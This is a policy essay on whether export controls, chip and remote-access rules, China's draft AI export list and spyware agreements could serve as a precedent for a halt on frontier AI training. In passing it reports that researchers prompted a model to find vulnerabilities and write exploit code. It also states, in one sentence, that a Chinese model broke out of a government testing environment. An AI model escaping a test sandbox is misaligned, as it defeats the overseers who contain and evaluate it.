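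Other governments have also bypassed Wassenaar. According to CSIS, France, Britain, Canada and Japan were among those that introduced their own controls in 2024 on technologies such as quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. In September that year the United States created a licence exception covering 24 technologies for countries with equivalent controls, and eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls. One jurisdiction's list can also affect controls in another. Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) explains that Norway copies the EU list into its own rules, and within the EU a member state can require a licence for an item that only another member has listed. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of such national lists with entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation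 of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

Officials and analysts have discussed making the split formal, under the name "Wassenaar minus one", with Russia as the one. CSIS considers three ways of doing this and finds problems with each:

- **Expelling Russia.** Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and any decision to do so would need Russia's own vote. Trying might also drive other members away.
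- **Founding a new regime.** Many countries' laws depend on the Wassenaar lists, so abandoning the arrangement could undermine their own controls. European governments also worry that a new group would look like a coalition against China.
- **Keeping Wassenaar and cooperating outside it.** Like-minded states would extend licence exceptions to one another, as the United States has begun to do. If partners don't adopt equivalent controls, Washington may go back to acting alone.

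Governments have mostly taken the last of these routes. This is a fair point in favour of Wassenaar as a first step, because the arrangement remained useful after consensus failed. The like-minded states already had officials who knew each other and a common list to add to. The EU justified the new entries by relying on its member states' participation in Wassenaar.

The same events also show that the common rule for updating the list had failed on some of the technologies that mattered most. How serious that failure is depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to keep advanced chips from certain buyers, the states that make the chips and the machines for producing them can achieve much of it themselves. Leaving Russia out weakens such a control very little, because Russia is not an important supplier of advanced chips. But a halt that excluded the United States or China would leave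 one of the two leading AI powers free to train. The smaller groups therefore strengthen the case for starting chip controls without everyone, but they don't solve the problem of a state that refuses to stop its own training.

They may even make that refusal more likely. Rivals have little reason to trust a group formed to keep technology from them if it later becomes the basis for restraint on all sides. The European worry about provoking China suggests that some governments already see this risk.

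### Other plans for a first step

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, come closer to rejecting Wassenaar as a model for AI. They studied it alongside four nuclear, chemical and biological arms control regimes, and they blame its reliance on consensus for gridlock and slow adaptation. Their leading recommendation is strong verification, which Wassenaar lacks, though they don't say drafters should ignore it. For AI they suggest either an agreement between the United States and China or a broader one that gives the leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes.

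*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also gives chip controls an early role, through a proposed Secure Chips Agreement that would serve as a non-proliferation treaty for AI. It pairs the agreement with an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. In a later phase, the agreement would reinforce the agency's safeguards and monitoring. The chip controls would thus support a separate inspection system, and the export control regime would not have to become an inspectorate itself.

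A gradual start could use measures other than export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to full restrictions on development. It argues that arms control agreements have come about in stages, and that governments can act now even though they lack the political will for a full agreement. If the early measures required governments to tell one another about large training runs on their territory, those governments would be practising part of what a halt would later require.

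## The case that export controls already restrain development

Export controls can restrain development in practice, even though they do not restrict it in law. The arguments so far have assumed there is no such effect. A company needs chips and staff to train a model, and it pays for the work out of the sales it expects to make. An export control can affect all three. If the effect is large enough, some models will never be built, and existing controls would be a closer precedent for a halt than their wording suggests.

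Export controls can restrain development by reducing the sales a developer expects. Suppose that training a model costs 100 and the developer expects to earn 70 at home and 60 abroad. It goes ahead, because 130 is more than 100. If its government then bans foreign sales, expected income falls to 70 and the developer has no commercial reason to start, although training is still legal. In a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Brockmann argues that governments could not control every transfer of widely usable models and training data without seriously disrupting AI development. He means this as an objection to broad controls, but someone who wants a halt could see the disruption as a reason to adopt them.

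The claim that export controls already restrain AI development depends on whether any control has stopped, shrunk or changed a training run. Chip controls have probably shrunk some Chinese runs. There is much less evidence of such effects from controls that work through staff, customers or foreign markets.

### Chips and rented computing

As the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of those chips, far out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this happened because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres in nearby countries. An American rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in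 China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power.

BIS now says the 2023 rule covered renting all along. It has also issued a new rule that explicitly covers renting and has been in force since 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

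The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a foreign data centre later begins to serve such customers above the threshold, its operator must get a licence for chips it already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that were already serving them have 90 days to apply for and obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), so their deadline is mid-February 2027.

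The threshold implies a rough limit on the size of a training run. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million units equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, together they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A data centre just under the American threshold would need a little over two years for a run of that size.

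Splitting the run between several data centres would not help, because centres that share a workload count as one. A Chinese developer that depended on rented American chips and could not get a licence would have to train something much smaller. The rule is about as close as export law has come to a ceiling on training. BIS excludes from it certain non-generative recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone.

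The new rule is too recent to have visibly affected any training run, so the evidence has to come from the older controls. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and it describes China as short of computing power compared with the United States. It adds that the shortage affects design, since laboratories with too few chips often build "mixture of experts" models, which have a very large number of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) but use only a small fraction of them on any one task. Developers with plenty of chips use this design too, so it is weak evidence of a shortage. Chinese companies' use of rented chips in neighbouring countries is better evidence, because they would have had less reason to send so much work abroad if they could have bought enough chips to use at home. Even so, some of those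 rented chips were probably running finished models for customers rather than training new ones.

It is less clear how much the shortage has reduced the capability of Chinese models. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be roughly eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. National Law Review, which reports both findings, adds that another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked first on a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

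That gap is about the longest delay the chip controls can have caused, unless Chinese developers would otherwise have overtaken the Americans, and some of it presumably has other causes. The controls made Chinese training runs smaller, but the resulting models were only about half a year late. A halt would restrain development much more than the controls have.

American chip policy has also been unsteady, so a Chinese developer planning a training run in 2025 or 2026 faced a limit that Washington kept changing for its own reasons. In April 2025 BIS privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, then allowed sales again in July. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further in January 2026 by moving exports of some more powerful chips to case-by-case review. The conditions include a cap tied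 to Nvidia's American shipments and a promise by cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on the chips, according to National Law Review. Ten months after that revision, BIS tightened the rules on renting chips.

The controls restrain only the rival's development. BIS (2026) says the new rule stops companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and describes its mission as promoting "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts transactions whose final user is an American-owned company if the exporter files monthly reports.

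If a Malaysian data centre loses a Chinese tenant, it can offer the same chips to an American one, which may use them to train a model just as large. The rule could therefore work as BIS intends without reducing total frontier training worldwide. It is evidence only that the United States will accept limits on Chinese training, which was already clear.

A defender of the view could answer that two rivals might restrain each other with export controls without signing a halt. China has leverage too. According to ChinaTalk, its list of controlled technologies has in recent years mostly covered things other countries depend on, such as methods for processing rare earths. But each government would be trying to stop the other while continuing its own AI development. Each would also have a reason to make the missing input at home, and once it could, the control would no longer restrain it.

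### The order against Anthropic

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Chips have these because a few factories make them and they have to be shipped, while a model's weights are only a file. The US government's order of 12 June nevertheless took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours, because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch off everyone's access.

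Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, but that Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic later tested a range of less capable models and reported that several could find the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The administration took the matter more seriously. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) relays David Sacks's claim that officials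 first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to an export order only afterwards.

The order arrived on 12 June as an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the licence requirement as covering any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, and reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

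Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). BIS had not held a formal interagency review. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a congressional committee that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks in talks with officials, while more than 100 cybersecurity specialists urged the government to lift the order, arguing that defenders needed the models. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He left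 the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

### Whether access is an export

To restrict customers through export law, the Commerce Department had to treat letting someone use a model as exporting it. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in a 2018 statute to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence users in certain countries might get the models. The lawyers think that concern had a factual basis, but they can find no precedent for restricting every foreign person worldwide on that ground.

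The dispute is about what counts as a "release" of technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order compares this with the treatment of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can barely follow. An American company may give object code to a foreign national in its own office, and this does not count as an export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

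The government might reply that a model's customers can copy its abilities by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that the rule on object code counts against this reply, since extraction is also possible with object code. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further and said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict online access at all.

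The government had a stronger case for restricting staff. Employees who work directly with the weights handle the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release. The order therefore had its firmest legal basis where it applied to foreign engineers who help build the laboratory's next model. This supports the view that export controls restrain development, because a future order aimed at such engineers might well survive in court.

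No court has ruled on these issues. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

BIS made a similar claim about chips in November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this, too, departed from the agency's earlier advice. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it once doubted it already had that power. If courts accept the new reading, American export law will cover some training by foreigners on chips that stay in one place, but it still would not cover an American company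 training on its own chips with American staff.

### Whether the order interrupted training

Anthropic reported no interruption to training or research in its statement of 12 June or its account of 30 June. It said on 12 June that access to all its other models would continue. The order did not forbid training, and there is no public evidence that a training run stopped or shrank.

The order may still have slowed research. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days, and engineers who relied on those models would have lost time. Anthropic did not describe any delays, but it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, which gave it a reason not to publicize them.

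The order led Anthropic to train an improved safety classifier during the suspension. The classifier is a smaller AI system that watches users' requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models and to set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Computing power used that way is not available for training, but the company gave no figure, and the effect on its next model is probably small.

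A longer or broader order could have restrained development more. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying the same rule to every laboratory would make frontier models unprofitable to develop. It added that developing them might even become illegal, because so many of their developers are foreigners.

The claim about profit follows the same reasoning as the example with invented numbers, and it is plausible if the rule lasts. Anthropic made the weaker claim that the government's standard, if applied across the industry, would essentially halt new *deployments*. A developer that can't deploy its models will eventually run short of money to train them, but a company that investors valued at more than $900 billion, and that was still selling its other models, would not run short in 18 days.

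The claim about illegality also assumes that the rule would cover models still in training and that the government would refuse licences for foreign staff. The June order, however, named two finished models. Even if both assumptions held, a laboratory could move its foreign staff to other projects and carry on with citizens alone. It would lose some of its best engineers and surely work more slowly, but it could still lawfully train a model of any size.

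One commentator in Fortune (2026) speculated that people who see AI as a threat to humanity's existence, perhaps including some Anthropic employees, might welcome the order because it could slow development. In the same article, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would return to China. If he is right, the United States would lose some development to its main rival. Neither prediction was properly tested, because the government let Anthropic's foreign staff back in after two weeks.

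### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 additions to the country's list of controlled technologies. Fourteen would ban exports and 26 would require export licences. One of the bans would cover AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson.

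A separate entry would require a licence to export the core technology of a large AI model, which includes its weights, its source code and important versions saved during training. ChinaTalk reports that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

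The last test is very broad, because a top-ten ranking on a single measure, such as training efficiency or the number of user requests, might be enough to meet it.

The commerce ministry allowed a month for comments. The ban and the three tests were still proposals when Ding and Anderson wrote in mid-November. But an interim requirement took effect at once, and it obliges companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including any transfer of control to a foreign owner.

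ChinaTalk connects that provision to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review later reversed the deal. A rule that makes it harder for developers to leave keeps development in China but does not reduce it.

The three tests could still influence what a Chinese company trains. No released Chinese model is thought to reach the FLOP threshold, but four exceed 2 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk notes that a laboratory could stay under the limit by choosing a smaller design. That would be a real change to a training run because of an export control. The amount of training might not fall at all, though. By a standard approximation, training a model takes

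6 × (active parameters) × (tokens of training data)

operations, where tokens are the small pieces into which developers divide text. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters in use for a given token count as active.

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active, on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the laboratory cuts the total to 1.9 trillion parameters but keeps 60 billion active, training takes the same compute and the model falls below the parameter threshold. The smaller model may be slightly worse, and it still needs a licence if it ranks in the world's top ten.

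The draft rules may even speed up some releases. They do not cover technology that is already public, so a company that has nearly finished a large model has a reason to publish the weights before the rules become final.

### What Chinese developers changed

Ding and Anderson report that China's leading developers responded to the proposal by releasing advanced models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users can no longer download the full version and modify it. The limit was not in force when the developers made these changes, which are the best evidence from AI export controls that a limit on selling a model abroad can change the model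 itself.

But the companies had other reasons to be careful. In October the American security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. American companies had also been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months.

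Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave his own reason at an event in Hong Kong that month, saying that models' cyber abilities would reach a point where they could do actual harm. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. So at least one company had become more careful without the draft. The draft probably added to the pressure on the others, but the reporting does not show how much.

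It also matters how a company weakens a model, because most of the available methods leave it with the original.

| What the developer does | What it still has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeps the weights and sells only access | The full model |
| Adds filters that block dangerous requests | The full model behind the filters |
| Uses further training to reduce the ability before release | The full model, if it saved the earlier version |
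| Leaves material on cyberattacks out of the training data | Probably only a weaker model |

Alibaba's decision is an example of keeping the weights. Tencent's is harder to classify because Ding and Anderson do not report what the company did to Hy4. But Tencent released the model within about six weeks of the draft, which left little time to retrain a large model from scratch. If the draft led to Tencent's decision, the company more likely made a late adjustment to an existing model, and it may well have kept the version it started from.

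Only the last method in the table, removing offensive material from training, prevents a developer from creating the ability. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this method balances cost and effectiveness well, though no method removes the risk completely. An export ban could push companies towards it. A developer that wants to sell abroad would have to produce a version without the banned ability, and training one clean model for every market may be cheaper than maintaining two. Training would use just as many chips, but the offensive ability would be absent or weaker at home as well as abroad, which is a small version of what a halt is meant to achieve.

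This restraint would also depend on the home government not wanting the capability. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that view has a strong reason to pay for the full version, and an export ban would still let a Chinese company build it and supply it to the state. The company would then have two models, the full one for the state and a limited one for export, and the ban would restrict only what foreigners could buy.

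### The American rule on model weights

The United States wrote a comparable rule almost two years before China's draft. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse unless the destination was on a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that foreigners had trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

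The American rule thus extended further abroad than the Chinese draft does, but it did not stop anyone from training a model. Even a foreign company that trained one on American chips would have needed an American licence only to send the weights elsewhere.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it has since rescinded, so a refused licence can't have stopped a training run. Developers might have changed their plans in advance, as some Chinese companies perhaps did in 2026, but they had reason to expect enforcement for only four months.

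The American rule covered only closed weights, and the Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public, so a developer can escape either rule by publishing its model. Someone worried about who might use a dangerous model would consider that the worst possible result. Publishing the weights would not excuse a developer under a training halt, because training the model would already have broken the rule.

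## Whether states have accepted limits on their own cyber capability

The precedent would be much stronger if states had agreed, outside Wassenaar, to limit the cyber tools they build for their own use. It would then be much harder to argue that the precedent differs in kind from a halt on AI development.

The Pall Mall Process is the most promising place to look for a limit that states have accepted on their own cyber capability. Britain and France launched this voluntary initiative in February 2024 to address the spread and irresponsible use of commercial cyber intrusion tools, which include spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. Its texts cover how states develop, buy and use these tools as well as how they export them.

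### What the Pall Mall texts ask of states

Twenty-six states took part in the founding declaration, which the UK government published in *The Pall Mall Process* (2025). In its first paragraph they recognised a need for "legitimate and responsible development and use" of intrusion tools, so they accepted that someone would build them. They added that nobody should develop or use the tools in ways that threaten human rights or the stability of cyberspace. They did not settle where legitimate use ends, and resolved only "to explore" the question.

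A more detailed text followed in April 2025, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). It is "voluntary and non-binding", and these are the clauses that bear most directly on a state's own capability:

| Clause | Operative words | What the state undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.a.i | "Ensuring" | Development, purchase, transfer and use serve only "lawful, legitimate and necessary purposes" |
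| 8.c.ii | "Exploring opportunities", "defining" | Align procurement rules, and settle who may buy, hold, sell and use the tools |
| 8.c.iii | "Exploring opportunities" | Bar irresponsible vendors from government contracts |
| 8.d.iii | "Collaborating when appropriate" | Act against development and use by criminals and similar groups |
| 9.a.iii | "Limiting" | Use the tools only where necessary for lawful purposes |
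| 10.a.ii | "Establishing or ensuring" | Have an independent body review government use |
| 11.b.i | "Defining" | Have a process for deciding what to do about newly discovered vulnerabilities |

Clause 8.a.i comes closest to a limit on building cyber tools. A state that followed it would stop its interior ministry from commissioning spyware to watch the opposition. The ministry could still commission an equally powerful tool to watch terrorists, because the Code names national security, defence and the investigation of serious crime as examples of lawful purposes. Since the clause limits what a tool is for, even a stricter version would not amount to a training halt, which would limit how capable a model could be, whatever its developer wanted it for.

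The Code's wording is softer on subjects other than use and export licensing. Seventeen of its 47 practices begin with "exploring". None involves a state stopping, capping or delaying the building of a tool for its own lawful use.

The texts also cover only commercial tools. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, points out that tools developed by governments are outside their scope. The Code therefore does not limit what an intelligence agency's own programmers can write.

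As a result, the commitments most affect states that have to buy their tools. Panagiotopoulos cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion tools. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told him that many governments with poorer militaries and intelligence agencies consider the tools important to their security and probably won't volunteer to be held to account for them. Some participants in the Process complained in 2025 that Britain and France wanted to restrict other states' access while championing their own spyware industries. The same complaint could be made about most export controls. In this respect the Process resembles Wassenaar more than its wording about development and use suggests.

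### What followed in 2026

The number of states that had signed the Code rose from 25 to 27, and in November 2026 the Process turned to companies. Fourteen governments, including the United States, endorsed guidelines for businesses that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools, as Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Under the guidelines, which carry no penalties, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and halt sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk.

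Fifteen of the 27 states that had signed the Code did not endorse the guidelines. Greece and Hungary, which signed the Code and have both had serious spyware scandals, are missing from the list of endorsers in Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, a Greek news report. States are more willing to sign a general code than to endorse detailed guidelines, even when neither is binding.

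The French foreign ministry told reporters that the guidelines "do not call into question uses that states consider legitimate" in national security, defence, cybersecurity and the fight against organised crime. This leaves each state to decide which of its own uses in these areas are legitimate.

Campaigners wanted more, but their demands mostly concerned sales and use. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said civil society had asked for mandatory technical kill switches, more transparency and stronger checks on customers (Starks 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). A kill switch would change how companies build spyware but would not stop them from building it. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre called for clear limits on use, binding conditions on government purchases, and enforceable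 law in place of voluntary guidance. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar 2026) also calls for a binding framework. Even if states met all these demands, they would still be free to develop their own tools.

Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that any signatory to the Code has changed its behaviour, and finds that spyware companies or their infrastructure remain in seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany. The Accord is not a neutral judge, because it is a coalition of technology companies, some of which make the products that spyware attacks. Hosting a spyware company does not breach the Code, which does not ask states to expel them. The finding on behaviour counts more against the Code, but Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that nobody has a clear way to track what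 countries do at home, so some changes may have gone unnoticed.

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur, makes a harsher criticism. She told Panagiotopoulos that the Process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. If she is right, a text meant to restrain states could make a later ban on spyware harder, because governments would have a document recognising their use as responsible. Paulus is more hopeful, and says that drafting the Code led governments to debate their use of these tools for the first time. Both could be right, but a government that has decided when it may use a tool has usually also found reasons to keep it.

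### The American spyware order

The United States has unilaterally adopted a binding limit on its own use of commercial spyware. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) provides that federal agencies "shall not make operational use" of commercial spyware when they determine that it poses significant counterintelligence or security risks to the government, or a significant risk that foreigners will use it improperly.

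The order lists warning signs that an agency should look for, including that a foreign government has used the product to break into American officials' devices, or that the vendor's products have helped a government to intimidate journalists or dissidents. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor has tried to fix the problem, for instance by cancelling contracts with abusive customers.

Suppose an agency wants to break into a suspect's phone. The order treats its options quite differently:

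- **Buying from a vendor with a bad record.** If the agency finds the risk significant, it may not use the product. Six senior officials, including the directors of the CIA and the NSA, can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.
- **Buying from a vendor with a clean record.** A senior official certifies that the risks are not significant. The agency head then notifies the national security adviser and waits up to seven days.
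- **Buying spyware to study it.** The ban does not apply to testing, research, cybersecurity or work on countermeasures.
- **Writing its own spyware.** The order does not apply, because it defines commercial spyware as a complete software suite supplied for commercial purposes.

*Spy Games* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also makes the last point and adds that the order does not mention state or local governments. Agencies can probably also buy a single exploit freely, since an exploit alone is not a complete suite.

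The American order is better evidence for the precedent than anything in the Pall Mall texts, because a major power legally barred its own intelligence services from using certain tools. But the order also suited American interests. Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* lists American diplomats and elected officials among the victims of spyware, and a government whose own staff are targets has a reason to cut the vendors' income. The United States also has some of the world's best state hackers and needs those vendors less than most states do, so the order, like the Wassenaar entries, required it to give up little.

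A president can also revoke an executive order without anyone else's approval. Donald Trump had not revoked this one by August 2025, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon that it had paused in 2024 to review for compliance with the order. The order therefore delayed a purchase, but the government itself decided whether the purchase complied. The Trump administration's endorsement of the Pall Mall guidelines in November 2026 suggests that it still accepts the general approach, though the guidelines do not cover tools that an agency writes itself.

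### How limits on use held up in Europe and at the UN

When EU members bought Pegasus, EU and human rights law already restricted how they could spy on their own citizens, whichever tool they used. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry concluded in 2023 that Poland and Hungary had nevertheless broken EU law in their use of spyware, whose targets included journalists and opposition politicians. It also criticised the Greek and Spanish governments, and complained that neither the member states nor EU institutions seemed eager to investigate.

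Even after these findings, the Parliament did not recommend a ban. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2024) describes the Parliament's June 2023 recommendations as strict conditions on government use. Someone in favour of a halt could cite this episode as a reason to control development, since a government can secretly misuse a tool only if it has one. The case for such a control may be good, but governments did not choose it even after seeing the alternative fail.

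In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus, and according to the UK government's text of the Pall Mall Code of Practice, every UN member has committed to act in accordance with this framework. China's agreement matters for a halt because China is outside both Wassenaar and the Pall Mall Process.

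Under one of the norms, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, which is again a limit on transfer. Under another, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that is contrary to its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. This goes further than anything in the Pall Mall texts in one respect, because it limits a state's own attacks even if it wrote the tools itself. But the experts also noted that a number of states were developing cyber capabilities for military purposes, and none of the norms calls for an end to this.

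The norm on infrastructure did not hold for long. In December 2015, five months after the experts reported, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denies such accusations. A single attack does not prove that the norm has no influence, since nobody can count the attacks a government decided against. States have also kept discussing the norms. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the voluntary norms and how to implement them among the topics of a week-long meeting in July 2026.

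### Frontier models in government hands

The US government has tried to remove limits on its own use of frontier AI models while adding limits on who else can have them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop them, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The June directive, issued a few months later, restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

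The contract dispute is weaker evidence against a halt than it may look. The department held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military use. A government could hold that view and still sign a treaty, which would be law it had agreed to and would also bind its rivals. The phrase "any lawful use" also leaves existing law in force.

Still, the exceptions were narrow and would have let the department use the models for nearly everything else. A government that resists such narrow limits on a tool it buys seems unlikely to accept a limit on whether anyone may build the next one, unless it gets something large in return. With spyware, the US government was at least willing to restrict what its agencies could use.

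### From limits on use to limits on possession

States have put some limits on buying and using cyber tools, but almost none on building them. Clause 8.a.i of the Code of Practice is a partial exception, but it is voluntary, covers only commercial tools and lets each state judge its own purposes. These limits make the precedent a little stronger than Wassenaar alone would, because some governments have accepted rules about their own conduct, but none has made the kind of sacrifice a halt would require.

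Defenders of the precedent can reasonably reply that limits on use have sometimes come before limits on possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Many parties also reserved the right to retaliate in kind and kept stockpiles for that purpose. States later banned possession of biological weapons in a 1972 treaty and of chemical weapons in a 1993 treaty, both of which refer back to the Protocol. An observer in 1930 would have been wrong to conclude that states would never limit building these weapons because they had so far limited only their use.

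The reply shows that the sequence can happen, but not that it usually does. In 1936 the naval powers agreed on rules for how submarines could attack merchant ships, but states still build submarines. Governments also started by giving up the weapons they valued least. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after his advisers concluded that such weapons had little military value, and the treaty banning them followed three years later. A treaty banning chemical weapons, which armies had found more useful, took another 21 years. Intelligence services use intrusion tools constantly, and governments expect far more from frontier AI.

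The Pall Mall texts are also a poor counterpart to the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol treated any use of poison gas in war as illegitimate, which made it hard for states to justify keeping the gas except as a deterrent. The Pall Mall states affirm that many uses of spyware are legitimate, which gives them a continuing reason to possess it. The UN norm on critical infrastructure is a closer counterpart because it condemns a type of attack. The biological weapons treaty came 47 years after the Protocol, and a ban on building the tools for such attacks would arrive in 2062 if it followed the UN norm by the same interval.

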